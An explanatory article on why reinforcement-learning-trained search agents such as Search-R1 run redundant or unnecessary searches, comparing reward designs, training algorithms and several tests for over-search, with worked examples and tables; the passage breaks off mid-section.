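# Redundant and unnecessary search calls in search agents trained by reinforcement learning

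## How are search agents trained, and what are they rewarded for?

A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine, read the results, and search again before it answers a question. Without the search engine, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights and ends where the training data ended. The older remedy was retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up passages once and gives them to the model together with the question. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this single lookup may return irrelevant passages and that the model cannot refine the query. These limits matter most for questions that need several linked facts, because the second query often depends on what the first one found.

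Early search agents followed hand-written prompts or imitated example transcripts. Researchers now mostly train them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends only on the final answer. Agents trained this way answer many more questions correctly than the same models do without search, but they also over-search, meaning they run searches they don't need. The training method in *SAAS* (2026) aims to reduce over-searching.

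### One question, three searches

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most widely copied training recipe. Its prompt instructs the model to reason whenever it receives new information, search if it lacks some knowledge, and answer once it needs no more external information. The prompt also says "You can search as many times as you want" and doesn't mention any downside to searching.

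One of their published examples asks for the birthplace, city and state, of the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious. The model first reasons that it has to identify the singer, and it issues a query about the fragrance. The passage that comes back is about a Britney Spears perfume. The model then searches for Spears's birthplace and gets a passage with the answer in it: McComb, Mississippi. It searches a third time anyway, for the location of McComb, Mississippi, reads that McComb is a city in Pike County, Mississippi, and gives the correct answer. (A version of the same model trained without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.)

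Jin and colleagues note that the model had enough information after the second search, and they interpret the third as self-verification. The third search looks more like a reasoning error, though, because just before it the model wrote that Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi, and that it therefore needed to find out which city and state that is.

The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it writes the marker that closes a search query, a program pauses it, sends the query to the search engine and adds the top three passages, up to 500 tokens of text, to the transcript. The model then continues writing with these passages in its context. If it produces neither a proper query nor an answer, the program adds a line telling it to rethink. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches its limit on actions, which Jin and colleagues set at four regardless of what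 the prompt says. The full record of reasoning, queries, results and answer is called a trajectory or, during training, a rollout.

### What earns the reward

At the end of the trajectory, the program extracts the answer and compares it with the reference answer. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to Search-R1, defines the reward as 1 if the two strings match and 0 if they don't. This is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer and not on how the model reached it. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether the model searched four times or not at all.

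The rule can also reject an answer that the retrieved passage supports. Another question in the Search-R1 examples asks for the title of Weezer's debut album. The model found a passage saying that the album was self-titled and often called "The Blue Album", and it answered "Weezer". The reference answer was "The Blue Album", so the attempt counted as a failure.

The outcome reward influences how often the agent searches, but only through the effect of searching on its answers. In the follow-up study, Jin and colleagues trained the same model with search engines of different quality. When the engine returned random passages, the agent soon stopped using it. With BM25, an older keyword-matching method, the agent searched more as training went on because it needed several attempts to find anything useful. With a stronger engine, it settled on a moderate number of searches. An agent rewarded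 only for its answers can therefore learn to stop searching when searching never helps. Learning that a particular search was unnecessary is harder, because that search does no visible harm to the answer.

The same study tested adding two rewards for intermediate steps. The first, for following the required format, mainly helped base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. With the GRPO algorithm, described below, it raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter base model from 0.350 to 0.420. The second gave partial credit to attempts that retrieved a passage containing the right answer but then answered wrongly. It had little effect, and the average score fell in three of the four comparisons.

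*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared the plain outcome reward with three methods that assign credit to individual steps. The plain outcome reward had the best average in three of five settings, which is a reasonable argument for using it if accuracy is the only goal. Most systems still use a binary reward at the end of each trajectory, according to *KnowGPO* (2026).

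### From a reward to an update

Training uses the single reward at the end of a trajectory to adjust the probability of every token the model wrote. The adjustment depends on the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt turned out than expected. The tokens become more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The two standard algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

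Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a second network, the value function or critic, which learns to predict the reward from a partly finished attempt. With Search-R1's settings, a token's advantage is roughly the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. Search-R1 also sets the discount factor to 1, so a correct answer gets the full reward even after four searches. A factor below 1 would shrink rewards that arrive later, which would mildly penalize long trajectories.

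PPO also limits the size of each training update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a clipped objective that gives no further benefit once the probability of a choice has moved beyond a set range in the favoured direction. In Search-R1, that range is 20 per cent above or below the choice's probability under the model that produced the attempts. A small penalty also discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point.

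Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, keeps the clipping and drops the critic. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt is compared with the others. For a group of $G$ trajectories with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of trajectory $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A correct attempt among mostly wrong ones gets a large positive advantage. If all the attempts succeed, or all fail, every numerator is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update apart from the drift penalty. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the dependence on peers is why people often run GRPO with many more samples per question than PPO. Search-R1 used only five, and each one involves real searches.

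With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token the model wrote in a trajectory the same advantage, whether the token belongs to the query that found the answer or to an unnecessary later one. PPO's critic can in principle give different tokens different advantages, but it also learns only from the final reward.

Neither PPO nor GRPO is clearly better for training search agents. In Jin and colleagues' original experiments, GRPO learned faster but sometimes collapsed late in training. PPO was steadier, and on the 7-billion-parameter base model it averaged 0.431, compared with 0.350 for GRPO. On the instruction-tuned version, GRPO averaged slightly higher, at 0.396 compared with 0.385 for PPO.

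A search agent's trajectory contains a lot of retrieved text that the model didn't write. If the update covered that text too, training would make the model more or less likely to produce sentences from Wikipedia, depending on whether the answer was right. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved text. The model still reads it, but it doesn't count toward the loss, the quantity from which the algorithm computes its update. With PPO on the 7-billion-parameter base model, masking raised the average score from 0.343 to 0.431.

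### The usual test bed

Much of the detailed research on over-search uses Search-R1's setup or a similar one. The models come from Qwen2.5, a family with downloadable weights, and usually have 3 or 7 billion parameters. They search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead of the live web, using E5, a retriever that turns queries and passages into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors best match the query. Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 on Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA together, then tested it on those two question sets and five others.

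Three of the seven sets consist mainly of single-hop questions, which need one fact. The other four consist of multi-hop questions, which need several linked facts, as in the question about the perfume, the singer and the birthplace. The table gives the share of exact matches that Jin and colleagues reported for the 7-billion-parameter base model after reinforcement learning with and without a search engine.

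| Question set | Type | Used in training | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | single-hop | yes | 29.7% | 48.0% |
| TriviaQA | single-hop | no | 53.9% | 63.8% |
| PopQA | single-hop | no | 20.2% | 45.7% |
| HotpotQA | multi-hop | yes | 24.2% | 43.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | multi-hop | no | 27.3% | 38.2% |
| MuSiQue | multi-hop | no | 8.3% | 19.6% |
| Bamboogle | multi-hop | no | 29.6% | 43.2% |

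The column without search roughly measures the model's parametric knowledge, though probably as an underestimate because exact matching is strict. The model could answer more than half the TriviaQA questions from memory, but only about one in twelve on MuSiQue. An agent that searches on every TriviaQA question will therefore run many unnecessary searches, and an over-search figure depends heavily on which question sets it includes.

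The Wikipedia dump lacks many of the documents needed to answer the training questions, which affects what agents learn from the reward. Zhao and colleagues checked it against the supporting documents listed for three of the multi-hop sets and found 295,331 of them missing. In their own training set of 9,000 questions, 3,321 lacked the evidence they needed. The Search-R1 agent still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. For 831 of those, every attempt in the group was correct, so GRPO made no update. On the other 866, about a tenth of the training set, the agent learned from a mixture of right and wrong answers to questions whose listed evidence it could not retrieve. Zhao and colleagues think many of the right answers were guesses from memory. The agent may well have searched before guessing, in which case the reward would have reinforced those searches along with the guess. Adding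 the missing documents raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between training algorithms.

These agents make few searches in absolute terms. With a limit of four searches, Zhao and colleagues' Search-R1 agents averaged about two per question. When they raised the limit to 32 in both training and testing, the average rose to about eight and accuracy fell by around 5 per cent, which they attribute to unstable training on long trajectories. They also found that eight searches are almost always enough for the usual multi-hop datasets.

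### Deep-research agents

Deep-research agents run the same loop on a larger scale. They search the open web, read whole pages as well as search results, and may make dozens or hundreds of tool calls on one task. *MiroThinker* (2025) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning that can make up to 600. The test setup in *W&D* (2026) is fairly typical. It includes a Google-based search tool, a tool that extracts information from web pages and, for some tasks, a code interpreter. The questions come from benchmarks such as BrowseComp and GAIA, which are much harder than HotpotQA. Some of these agents also accumulate more text than they can handle at once. In *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), the agent can restart with only the original question to stay within its limit, but it can then no longer see the queries it has already tried.

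Training such agents on the live web is awkward, and some developers avoid it. The agent in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trained on local collections of documents, with a limit of 20 rounds of tool calls, and used Google only at test time. The reward is often different too, because a long report has no single string to match. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026), a language model grades the report against a list of criteria, and the agent gets further scores for citations, format and searching. The search score is the number of tool calls divided by three, up to a maximum of 1, so an agent that could write a good report after one call would get only a third of that score if it stopped there. Because this reward counts tool calls whether or not they are needed, findings about agents trained only on answers don't automatically apply to agents trained this way.

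### Why the number of searches matters

The plainest reason to avoid unnecessary searches is that they cost money. Commercial search services charge for queries, and training requires many queries because the model attempts each question several times and searches several times per attempt. Zhao and colleagues used a local copy of Wikipedia for all of their roughly 100 training experiments because web search would have cost too much. Searches also take time, since the model in the Search-R1 loop has to wait for the results before it can continue writing. Each search also adds text that the model has to process. When Jin and colleagues varied the number of passages per search, the average score was 0.375 with one passage, 0.431 with three and 0.400 with five. They suspect that the score fell at five because the extra passages brought in noise. This is only indirect evidence about the number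 of searches, but one of their failed examples shows how further searching can go wrong. Asked who directed a film starring the actors Steve Cochran and Ray Teal, the agent ran the same query twice and got the same passage both times. It then searched for the director Sam Peckinpah by name, got a passage about him, and answered "Sam Peckinpah" instead of the correct answer, Louis King.

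## When is a search unnecessary, and how can one tell?

In the Britney Spears example, the transcript shows that the third search was unnecessary, because the passage from the second had already named McComb, Mississippi. It is harder to tell whether the agent needed its first search, because the transcript doesn't show what the model could have answered from memory. A definition of over-search has to cover searches for information the agent has already retrieved and searches for information the model already knows, and a test for it has to run automatically on thousands of transcripts.

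*Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a trajectory into steps $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and defines over-search for individual steps. In a search step, the model writes reasoning and a query, receives the retrieved text, and arrives at an answer $a_t$ to that query. Step $t$ is an over-search when the model could have derived $a_t$ from its parametric knowledge $M$ and the earlier steps $s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}$ alone. Under-search is the opposite mistake, in which the model doesn't search and its answer $a_t$ differs from the true answer $a_t^*$.

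Only the definition of under-search depends on the correct answer. A search can therefore count as an over-search even if the model answers incorrectly, as long as it would have given the same answer without searching.

The definition also combines what the model remembers with what it has already read. *SAAS* separates the two. A search is unnecessary if the model could have answered from its parametric knowledge, and redundant if the evidence already retrieved was enough to answer the question. A search can be both, for example when the agent looks up a fact that it already knew and has also just read.

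A duplicate query is the same as, or nearly the same as, an earlier query in the same trajectory. Researchers often measure this with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two queries share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) counts a query as a repeat if its similarity to the previous query is at least 0.85. That rule misses a repeat that comes several searches later. *MARS* (2026) instead merges the near-duplicates in a trajectory and counts the distinct commands that remain.

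Both rules depend on wording, so a small change can get a repeated query past a strict threshold. *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the *Search Wisely* group, includes a transcript in which an agent searched for "What is the performer of the song 'Slow Down'?" and then for "Who is the performer of the song 'Slow Down'?" The queries share seven of nine distinct words, so their similarity is 0.78 and the second doesn't count as a repeat at a threshold of 0.85. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) also compares queries by their embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning, and by the documents they return.

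Repeating a query can be useful on the live web, where the first attempt may have failed for technical reasons or the results may have changed. It is pointless with the fixed copy of Wikipedia that usually serves as the test bed, because an identical query returns identical passages.

### A trajectory with four searches

An invented example makes it easier to compare the tests. A model is asked in which city the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born. The correct answer is Copenhagen. The model reliably knows that Jørn Utzon designed the building but is unsure where he was born. In ten attempts without a search engine, it answers Aalborg, the Danish city where Utzon grew up, eight times and Copenhagen twice. With a search engine, it makes four searches and then answers Copenhagen.

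| Search | Query | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | who designed the Sydney Opera House | Jørn Utzon designed it |
| 2 | Jørn Utzon birthplace | Utzon was born in Copenhagen |
| 3 | Jørn Utzon place of birth | the same passages as for search 2 |
| 4 | was the architect born in Aalborg | a new passage: Utzon was born in Copenhagen and grew up in Aalborg |

By the definitions above, search 1 was unnecessary and search 2 was needed. Searches 3 and 4 were redundant. Search 3 was also a duplicate in meaning of search 2, although their Jaccard similarity is only 0.33.

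### Making the model answer without the search

*Search Wisely* tests whether a search was necessary by making the agent continue without it. A separate reasoning model, QwQ-32B, divides the transcript into steps. For each search step, a program keeps the transcript up to the query, including the reasoning just before it, and adds a sentence that starts "I will use my own knowledge to answer this query". The agent then answers, and QwQ-32B compares this answer with the one the agent reached after searching. If the two are equivalent, the step counts as an over-search.

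In the example, the model names Utzon without search 1, so the test flags that search. Without search 2, it will probably answer Aalborg instead of Copenhagen, so the test does not flag that search. Copenhagen is already in the transcript before searches 3 and 4, so the test flags both, assuming the model uses the transcript. The formal definition allows this, but the added sentence mentions only the model's own knowledge, and a model that followed that sentence literally might answer Aalborg again.

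*HiPRAG* criticizes this test because the added sentence can clash with the agent's reasoning and produce poor answers. Continuing from a long transcript also takes a lot of computation. HiPRAG instead gives the model only the query, as a stand-alone question. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, then decides whether the model's answer means the same as the conclusion the agent drew after searching. HiPRAG also makes the agent write in marked steps, each with its own conclusion, so that a simple program can find the parts to compare. In Search-R1's format, a single block of reasoning often contains both the conclusion from one search and the plan for the next.

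The verdicts on the example change. The model can still name the architect, so the test flags search 1. It will probably answer Aalborg to queries 2 and 3, so the test flags neither search, even though search 3 only repeats search 2. Query 4 doesn't identify the architect, so the model can't answer it without the transcript, and the test doesn't flag search 4 either.

Both papers report a step-level over-search rate. For a set $D$ of trajectories, it is

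$$\text{step-level rate} = \frac{\sum_{T \in D} (\text{search steps in } T \text{ that the test flags})}{\sum_{T \in D} (\text{search steps in } T)}$$

The example has an unnecessary-search rate of 75 per cent under the *Search Wisely* test and 25 per cent under the HiPRAG test, so a rate means little without knowing the test. The rate also doesn't show how many searches an agent makes. An agent whose only search is unnecessary has a rate of 100 per cent, while one that makes ten searches, three of them unnecessary, has a rate of 30 per cent.

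To validate their test, Wu and colleagues labelled the steps of 200 trajectories by hand and found that GPT-4.1 mini's over-search verdicts were 98.3 per cent accurate. Smaller open-weight judge models scored 97.5 and 96.5 per cent. These figures are less reassuring than they look because the test flags only 2 to 9 per cent of search steps on average in the models HiPRAG trained, so a judge that never flagged anything would be right more than 90 per cent of the time. Hand labelling is also limited, since people can check whether two answers mean the same thing but can't tell from a transcript whether the model knew the answer or guessed it.

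### Finding the questions that needed no search

*SAAS* also measures over-search for whole questions. It first finds the set $D_{\text{para}}$ of questions that the model answers correctly without a search engine. It then calculates the question-level over-search ratio, which is the share of those questions on which the agent searches anyway:

$$\text{question-level ratio} = \frac{|\{q \in D_{\text{para}} : \text{the agent searches at least once on } q\}|}{|D_{\text{para}}|}$$

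Unlike the two step-level tests, this one uses the dataset's reference answer. A judge model compares it with the answer given without search, so a confident wrong answer doesn't count as knowledge.

The ratio also counts whole questions rather than individual searches. The model in the example usually answers Aalborg without search, so the question usually stays out of $D_{\text{para}}$ and none of the four searches counts, not even search 1, although the model could already name the architect. This will happen often with multi-hop questions, because a model that can recall two of three facts still can't answer the question without search. If the model happens to answer Copenhagen, the question enters the set and counts as over-searched, whether the agent searched once or four times.

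Whether a question needs a search also depends on the model. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tested four small models on the same arithmetic and factual questions and found that each could answer a substantially different set without tools. Earlier researchers had often asked people or a strong model to label each question once as needing a tool or not, but such a label can't be right for every agent. When two agents have different question-level ratios, part of the difference may come from which questions each can answer without searching.

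### Counting hops

Some datasets record how many hops each question has. *Search Wisely* compares this number with the number of searches on MuSiQue and Bamboogle and treats any excess as a sign of over-search. The example has two hops and four searches, so two searches are excess. The comparison needs no second run of the model and no judge.

The number of hops in a question can differ from the number of searches an agent needs. If a question requires identifying an architect and then finding their birthplace, a model that already knows one of those facts needs only one search, even though two would match the number of hops. An agent could also match it by searching for the architect twice and guessing the birthplace. Extra searches, meanwhile, may be attempts to recover from a bad result. In *Search Wisely*'s data for Search-R1 on MuSiQue, 83 per cent of the trajectories with more searches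 than hops ended in a wrong answer, compared with 69 per cent of those where the numbers matched. In many of the trajectories with extra searches, the agent had probably not found what it needed, so we can't assume that it already had the answer when it kept searching.

### Finding the point where the evidence was enough

To count redundant searches, one has to know when the agent had enough evidence. Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSearch*, find this point by asking for an early answer. After every search, they give the model the transcript so far and prompt it to answer the original question. The point of sufficiency is the first search after which this intermediate answer exactly matches the reference answer:

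$$t_c = \min\{t : \text{the answer after search } t \text{ matches the reference answer}\}$$

Every search after $t_c$ counts as over-search. In the example, the model will probably answer Aalborg after search 1 and Copenhagen after search 2. If so, $t_c$ is 2, and the test flags searches 3 and 4.

The test can never flag the first search as redundant, because the model isn't prompted for an answer until after that search. It also doesn't distinguish a correct intermediate answer based on the evidence from one based on memory. If the model happened to say Copenhagen after search 1, $t_c$ would be 1 and search 2 would look redundant, although nothing retrieved by then mentioned Utzon's birthplace. Exact matching causes the opposite error, making later searches look useful when the agent already has the right answer in a different wording.

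During training, SAAS uses a rougher estimate of how many searches a question needs, which is the smallest number used in any correct attempt at that question. This method doesn't use intermediate answers, but one attempt that searched once and guessed correctly can make the estimate too low for all the others.

The table shows the most likely verdicts of all five tests on the same four searches.

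| Test | Searches it flags | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the transcript without searching (*Search Wisely*) | 1, 3 and 4 | 75% of steps |
| Answer the query alone (*HiPRAG*) | 1 | 25% of steps |
| Answer the question without search (*SAAS*) | none | question left out |
| Compare searches with hops (*Search Wisely*) | doesn't identify them | two more than the hops |
| Answer the question after each search (*AutoSearch*) | 3 and 4 | 50% of steps |

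### A memory test under the name of redundancy

*SAAS* also reports a step-level ratio, which it describes as the share of redundant searches. It interprets a low ratio as a sign that the agent has learned to stop once it has enough evidence. The ratio is based on a test from HiPRAG, in which the model answers each query from memory and a judge decides whether that answer agrees with the search result. (The SAAS judge also sees the query, which should make the comparison somewhat easier.) This test shows what the model could have answered from memory, but not whether the agent already had enough evidence.

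In the example, the ratio would count search 1, which came before any evidence, but not the two redundant searches. An agent's ratio would still fall if it learned to skip searches for facts it knows but kept repeating searches for facts it doesn't. The step-level results in SAAS are therefore evidence about unnecessary searches, not about when an agent stops searching.

In a separate analysis of training, SAAS does track redundancy in the other sense, plotting the share of searches made after the agent had sufficient evidence. It doesn't say how sufficiency was judged. This share approaches 50 per cent late in training, while the step-level ratio averages about 15 per cent for finished agents trained only on answers. The difference is unsurprising if the two figures measure different things.

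### Agreement, luck and missing context

The step-level tests in *Search Wisely* and HiPRAG check whether two answers agree, not whether either is correct. *Search Wisely*'s test therefore doesn't establish that the agent could have answered the flagged queries correctly without searching, which is how the paper describes them. Suppose search 2 had returned nothing useful and the agent had fallen back on Aalborg. Its answers with and without the search would then agree, and both tests would flag the one search the agent needed. This may happen fairly often with the usual Wikipedia copy, which lacks the evidence for many of the questions. The tests can also make the reverse error. If the model would have answered correctly without searching but a misleading passage leads it to a wrong answer, the two answers differ and the tests count the harmful search as necessary. Comparing both answers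 with the correct one would fix this, but the agent writes its own queries and the datasets have no reference answers for them.

It helps to separate whether the model needed help from whether the search gave it any, as Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, do. In their framework, a model needs a tool if its score without the tool is below an acceptable level. The utility of the tool on a task $x$ is the difference it makes to the score:

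$$\Delta(x) = s_{\text{with tool}}(x) - s_{\text{without tool}}(x)$$

A search can be wasted even when the model doesn't know the answer, because it may find nothing useful. In one experiment, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had to describe 500 people, places and other entities. It was judged to need help with 350 of them, but searching improved the description in only 44 per cent of those cases. The memory tests would not detect that the other searches were wasted.

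If a test samples only one answer, a model can pass it by luck. A model that gives the right birthplace in two attempts out of ten will pass 20 per cent of the time. Researchers can sample more answers, but then they have to decide how many must be correct. During training, SAAS samples four answers to each question without search and treats the question as answerable if at least two are correct. Cheng and colleagues require ten correct answers out of ten, because a model that is only sometimes right can still benefit from a tool. *SearchArt* (2026), which builds training questions for search agents, treats even one correct answer as a sign that a question may not need search.

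The table shows how often a question would count as answerable from memory under each kind of rule, assuming that every attempt has the same chance of being correct, independent of the others.

| Chance of a correct attempt | One attempt | At least 1 of 4 | At least 2 of 4 | All 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 59% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 69% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% | 35% |

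A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question would pass the two-of-four rule 69 per cent of the time. The ten-of-ten rule excludes almost all such guesses, but about two thirds of the time it also rejects a model that has a 90 per cent chance of being right on each attempt. Which error is worse depends on the purpose. SearchArt is meant to select questions that require searching, so it can discard some good ones without much harm. A claim that an agent over-searches should rest on a stricter rule, and I think this applies to SAAS's own ratio too, whose definition sets no number of attempts.

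A query can also lose its meaning outside the transcript, as query 4 does. *HiPRAG* gives a real example, in which the full question asked for the birthplace of the performer of "Slow Down (Lacy J. Dalton Song)" and so named the performer. The agent missed this, searched twice for the performer of "Slow Down", found three other artists, and looked up the birthplace of each. HiPRAG calls all five searches unnecessary, but it names only the last, for Selena Gomez's birthplace, as one that its test detected. A model given only "Who is the performer of the song 'Slow Down'?" cannot detect that the full question contained the answer. The three birthplace searches were useless because they were for the wrong artists, whether or not the agent already knew those birthplaces.

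### When a confirming search is worth making

Search 4 in the example was reasonable, even though it came after a passage with the correct answer. The model would probably have answered Aalborg from memory, one source gave Copenhagen, and the new passage explained the conflict. If the first source had been wrong, the same search might have revealed the error.

The agent also has to decide before it sees the results. Wu, Lee and colleagues describe the ideal policy, which uses a tool only when the tool improves the result, as "not a deployable policy", because it requires knowing in advance the results both with and without the tool. They trained small classifiers on models' internal activations to predict these outcomes. The classifiers were generally better than a model's own reports at predicting whether the model needed help, but they couldn't reliably predict whether a tool call would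 improve the result.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent answers 80 per cent of a certain kind of question correctly from memory and 95 per cent after a search, and that searching never spoils a correct answer. If it always searches, at least 80 per cent of its searches confirm what it would have answered anyway, and a perfect agreement test flags them all. Yet the searches cut its errors from 20 per cent to 5. If a correct answer is worth $V$ and a search costs $c$, always searching beats never searching when

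$$(0.95 - 0.80)\,V > c$$

A sensible policy can therefore have a high over-search rate. The agent could do better only if it could tell in advance which of its answers were doubtful, and the argument about confirming searches depends mostly on whether it can.

Some systems are designed to search for confirmation. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) adds a verifier, a second agent that searches for evidence about a proposed answer and assigns it a confidence score. The system uses these scores to choose among several proposed answers. A test that treated every search after the correct answer first appeared as unnecessary would flag all the verifier's searches on correct proposals.

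Searches made to confirm an answer can also do harm. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents, and traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, the key information in more than half the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved document. The paper then removed all the documents that supported the correct answers and left irrelevant and misleading ones. Without tools, the six models answered an average of 26.1 per cent of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. With search over the remaining documents, the average was 6.2 per cent.

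The agents evidently gave up many correct answers when they couldn't confirm them, a serious loss that an agent answering from memory would have avoided. But the experiment removed every supporting document, which is an extreme condition, so it doesn't show that searching to confirm an answer is harmful when good evidence is available.

*StepSearch* (2025) is stricter, arguing that "repetitive confirmatory queries both waste budget and amplify hallucinations". Its penalty, though, depends on the share of retrieved documents the agent has already seen. Search 3 in the example would get the full penalty because it returned the same passages as search 2, while search 4 would get a smaller one because it found something new. That distinction seems right, since an agent can confirm something with a second source but not by rereading the same passage.

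## How often do trained agents search for what they already know?

*Search Wisely* estimates that Search-R1 would have reached the same answer without searching on 27.7 per cent of its search steps, and R1-Searcher, a similar agent from another research group, on 20.2 per cent. Both agents were already trained and used the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They answered questions from four multi-hop sets (2WikiMultiHopQA, Bamboogle, HotpotQA and MuSiQue) and then had to continue from their own transcripts with a search left out. The percentages count the steps where the agent still gave an equivalent answer.

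The two agents differ much more in how often they make more searches than the question has hops. Search-R1 did so on 51.2 per cent of MuSiQue questions and 40.8 per cent of Bamboogle questions, while R1-Searcher did so on only 10.6 and 6.4 per cent. Evidently, one agent can search far more than another and still have only a slightly higher step-level rate. Not all of the extra searches were wasted, though, since the agent was probably often still looking for evidence.

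### Agents that search on every question

*SAAS* used GRPO, with a reward only for the answer, to train agents from Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. For all three models and in all seven question sets, the agents searched on 100 per cent of the questions that the model could answer without searching. The step-level rates were much lower, at 15.6, 15.4 and 13.3 per cent respectively.

An agent that searches on every question will score 100 per cent on the question-level ratio, whatever it knows. The agents here almost certainly did this, because they averaged between 2.2 and 2.9 searches per question and, early in training, had almost entirely stopped answering without a search. So the score reflects agents that had stopped choosing whether to search, rather than agents that tried to separate what they knew from what they didn't and got it wrong every time.

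Among the other 7B agents in the same comparison, Search-R1 searched on 82.8 per cent of the questions it could answer alone. Oddly, it searched on fewer of these questions in the harder sets, averaging 74 per cent over the four multi-hop sets and 94 per cent over the three single-hop ones. StepSearch and HiPRAG, whose training adds rewards for better search behaviour, searched on 99.9 and 100 per cent. The lowest rate among these agents, 52.5 per cent, came from one trained without reinforcement learning. The researchers had fine-tuned it on its own correct attempts, some made with the search engine and some without. It was also slightly more accurate than their Search-R1 agent, at 45.7 per cent compared with 42.9, so a model of this size doesn't have to search on every question to do reasonably well on these sets.

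SAAS may treat some questions as answerable only because the model guessed correctly. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) largely avoids this problem by testing commercial models on questions that they answer correctly from memory 98.5 to 99.5 per cent of the time, so almost any search is unnecessary. It also tests them on a second group of questions, which they answered correctly only 19 to 39 per cent of the time without search, mostly because they often declined to answer. Mistral Small rarely searched even on these, so not all language models search by default.

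The same study does not conclude from Gemini 2.5 Flash's perfect score that the model searches on every kind of question, because the signal meant to show whether it had searched never changed. The 100 per cent figure in SAAS is more reliable, because the same measurement gave lower values for other agents.

### A low rate can go with a lot of searching

An agent can search on every question it could answer from memory even if only 15 or 30 per cent of its individual searches are for facts it already knows. On 100 TriviaQA questions, the 7B agent trained by GRPO makes 226 searches, and SAAS's memory test flags about 68 of them as unnecessary. The untrained model can answer about 56 of the 100 questions without searching. The agent would reach about 68 unnecessary searches if it looked up one known fact for each of those 56 questions and a few more for the rest. The model couldn't answer the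 other 158 or so queries from memory, though some of them may be repeats.

The table compares the agents that SAAS tested on the 7B model. The last column is the number of searches per question times the step-level rate, calculated for each question set and then averaged over the seven sets.

| Agent | Answerable questions searched | Search steps flagged | Searches per question | Flagged searches per 100 questions |
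|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, answer reward only | 100% | 15.4% | 2.94 | 42 |
| Search-R1 | 82.8% | 18.9% | 1.25 | 23 |
| StepSearch | 99.9% | 24.3% | 1.69 | 39 |
| HiPRAG | 100% | 19.5% | 2.19 | 42 |
| Fine-tuned on correct attempts | 52.5% | 14.8% | 1.56 | 21 |

The GRPO agent has a slightly lower step-level rate of flagged searches than Search-R1, but it makes nearly twice as many flagged searches because it searches more than twice as often overall.

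The contrast is sharpest on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the GRPO agent made 3.86 searches per question out of five allowed. Its step-level rate was only 3.7 per cent, or about 14 flagged searches in 386. The model apparently knows few of the facts this dataset asks about, so a memory test flags few searches, no matter how often the agent repeats one.

Pointless searches can lower the share of searches that are for facts the agent already knows. Suppose an agent makes two searches, one of them for a fact it already knows, so that share is 50 per cent. If it then repeats the other query three times on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, it gets the same results each time. Four of its five searches are now wasted, but the share has fallen to 20 per cent.

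SAAS's results suggest that many of the unflagged searches were unnecessary. On the Qwen3 model, the agent trained only on answers made 2.89 searches per 2WikiMultiHopQA question, with a step-level rate of 2.7 per cent. A second agent, trained from the same model to search less, made 1.79 searches per question and answered 53.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 50.2 per cent for the first. On the 7B model, searches fell further, from 3.86 to 1.18 per question, but accuracy also fell, from 49.2 to 45.9 per cent, so some of those searches had been useful.

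The raw number of searches is therefore worth reporting next to any rate, but a high count can come from poor queries as well as from a habit of looking up known facts, and the two problems would need different remedies. Zhao and colleagues compared agents from four training algorithms and found that those with weaker queries tended to compensate by searching more. Agents trained with one of the algorithms, GiGPO, retrieved more of the needed evidence and searched fewer times.

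### Repeated queries

Exact repeats are easier to count than unnecessary searches, because counting them doesn't require knowing what the model knows. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 agents with GRPO and an exact-match reward, in a setup close to Search-R1's. They checked the agents' trajectories on the seven usual question sets for three faults: repeating a query, making an invalid search (such as one with a broken marker or an empty query), and not searching at all.

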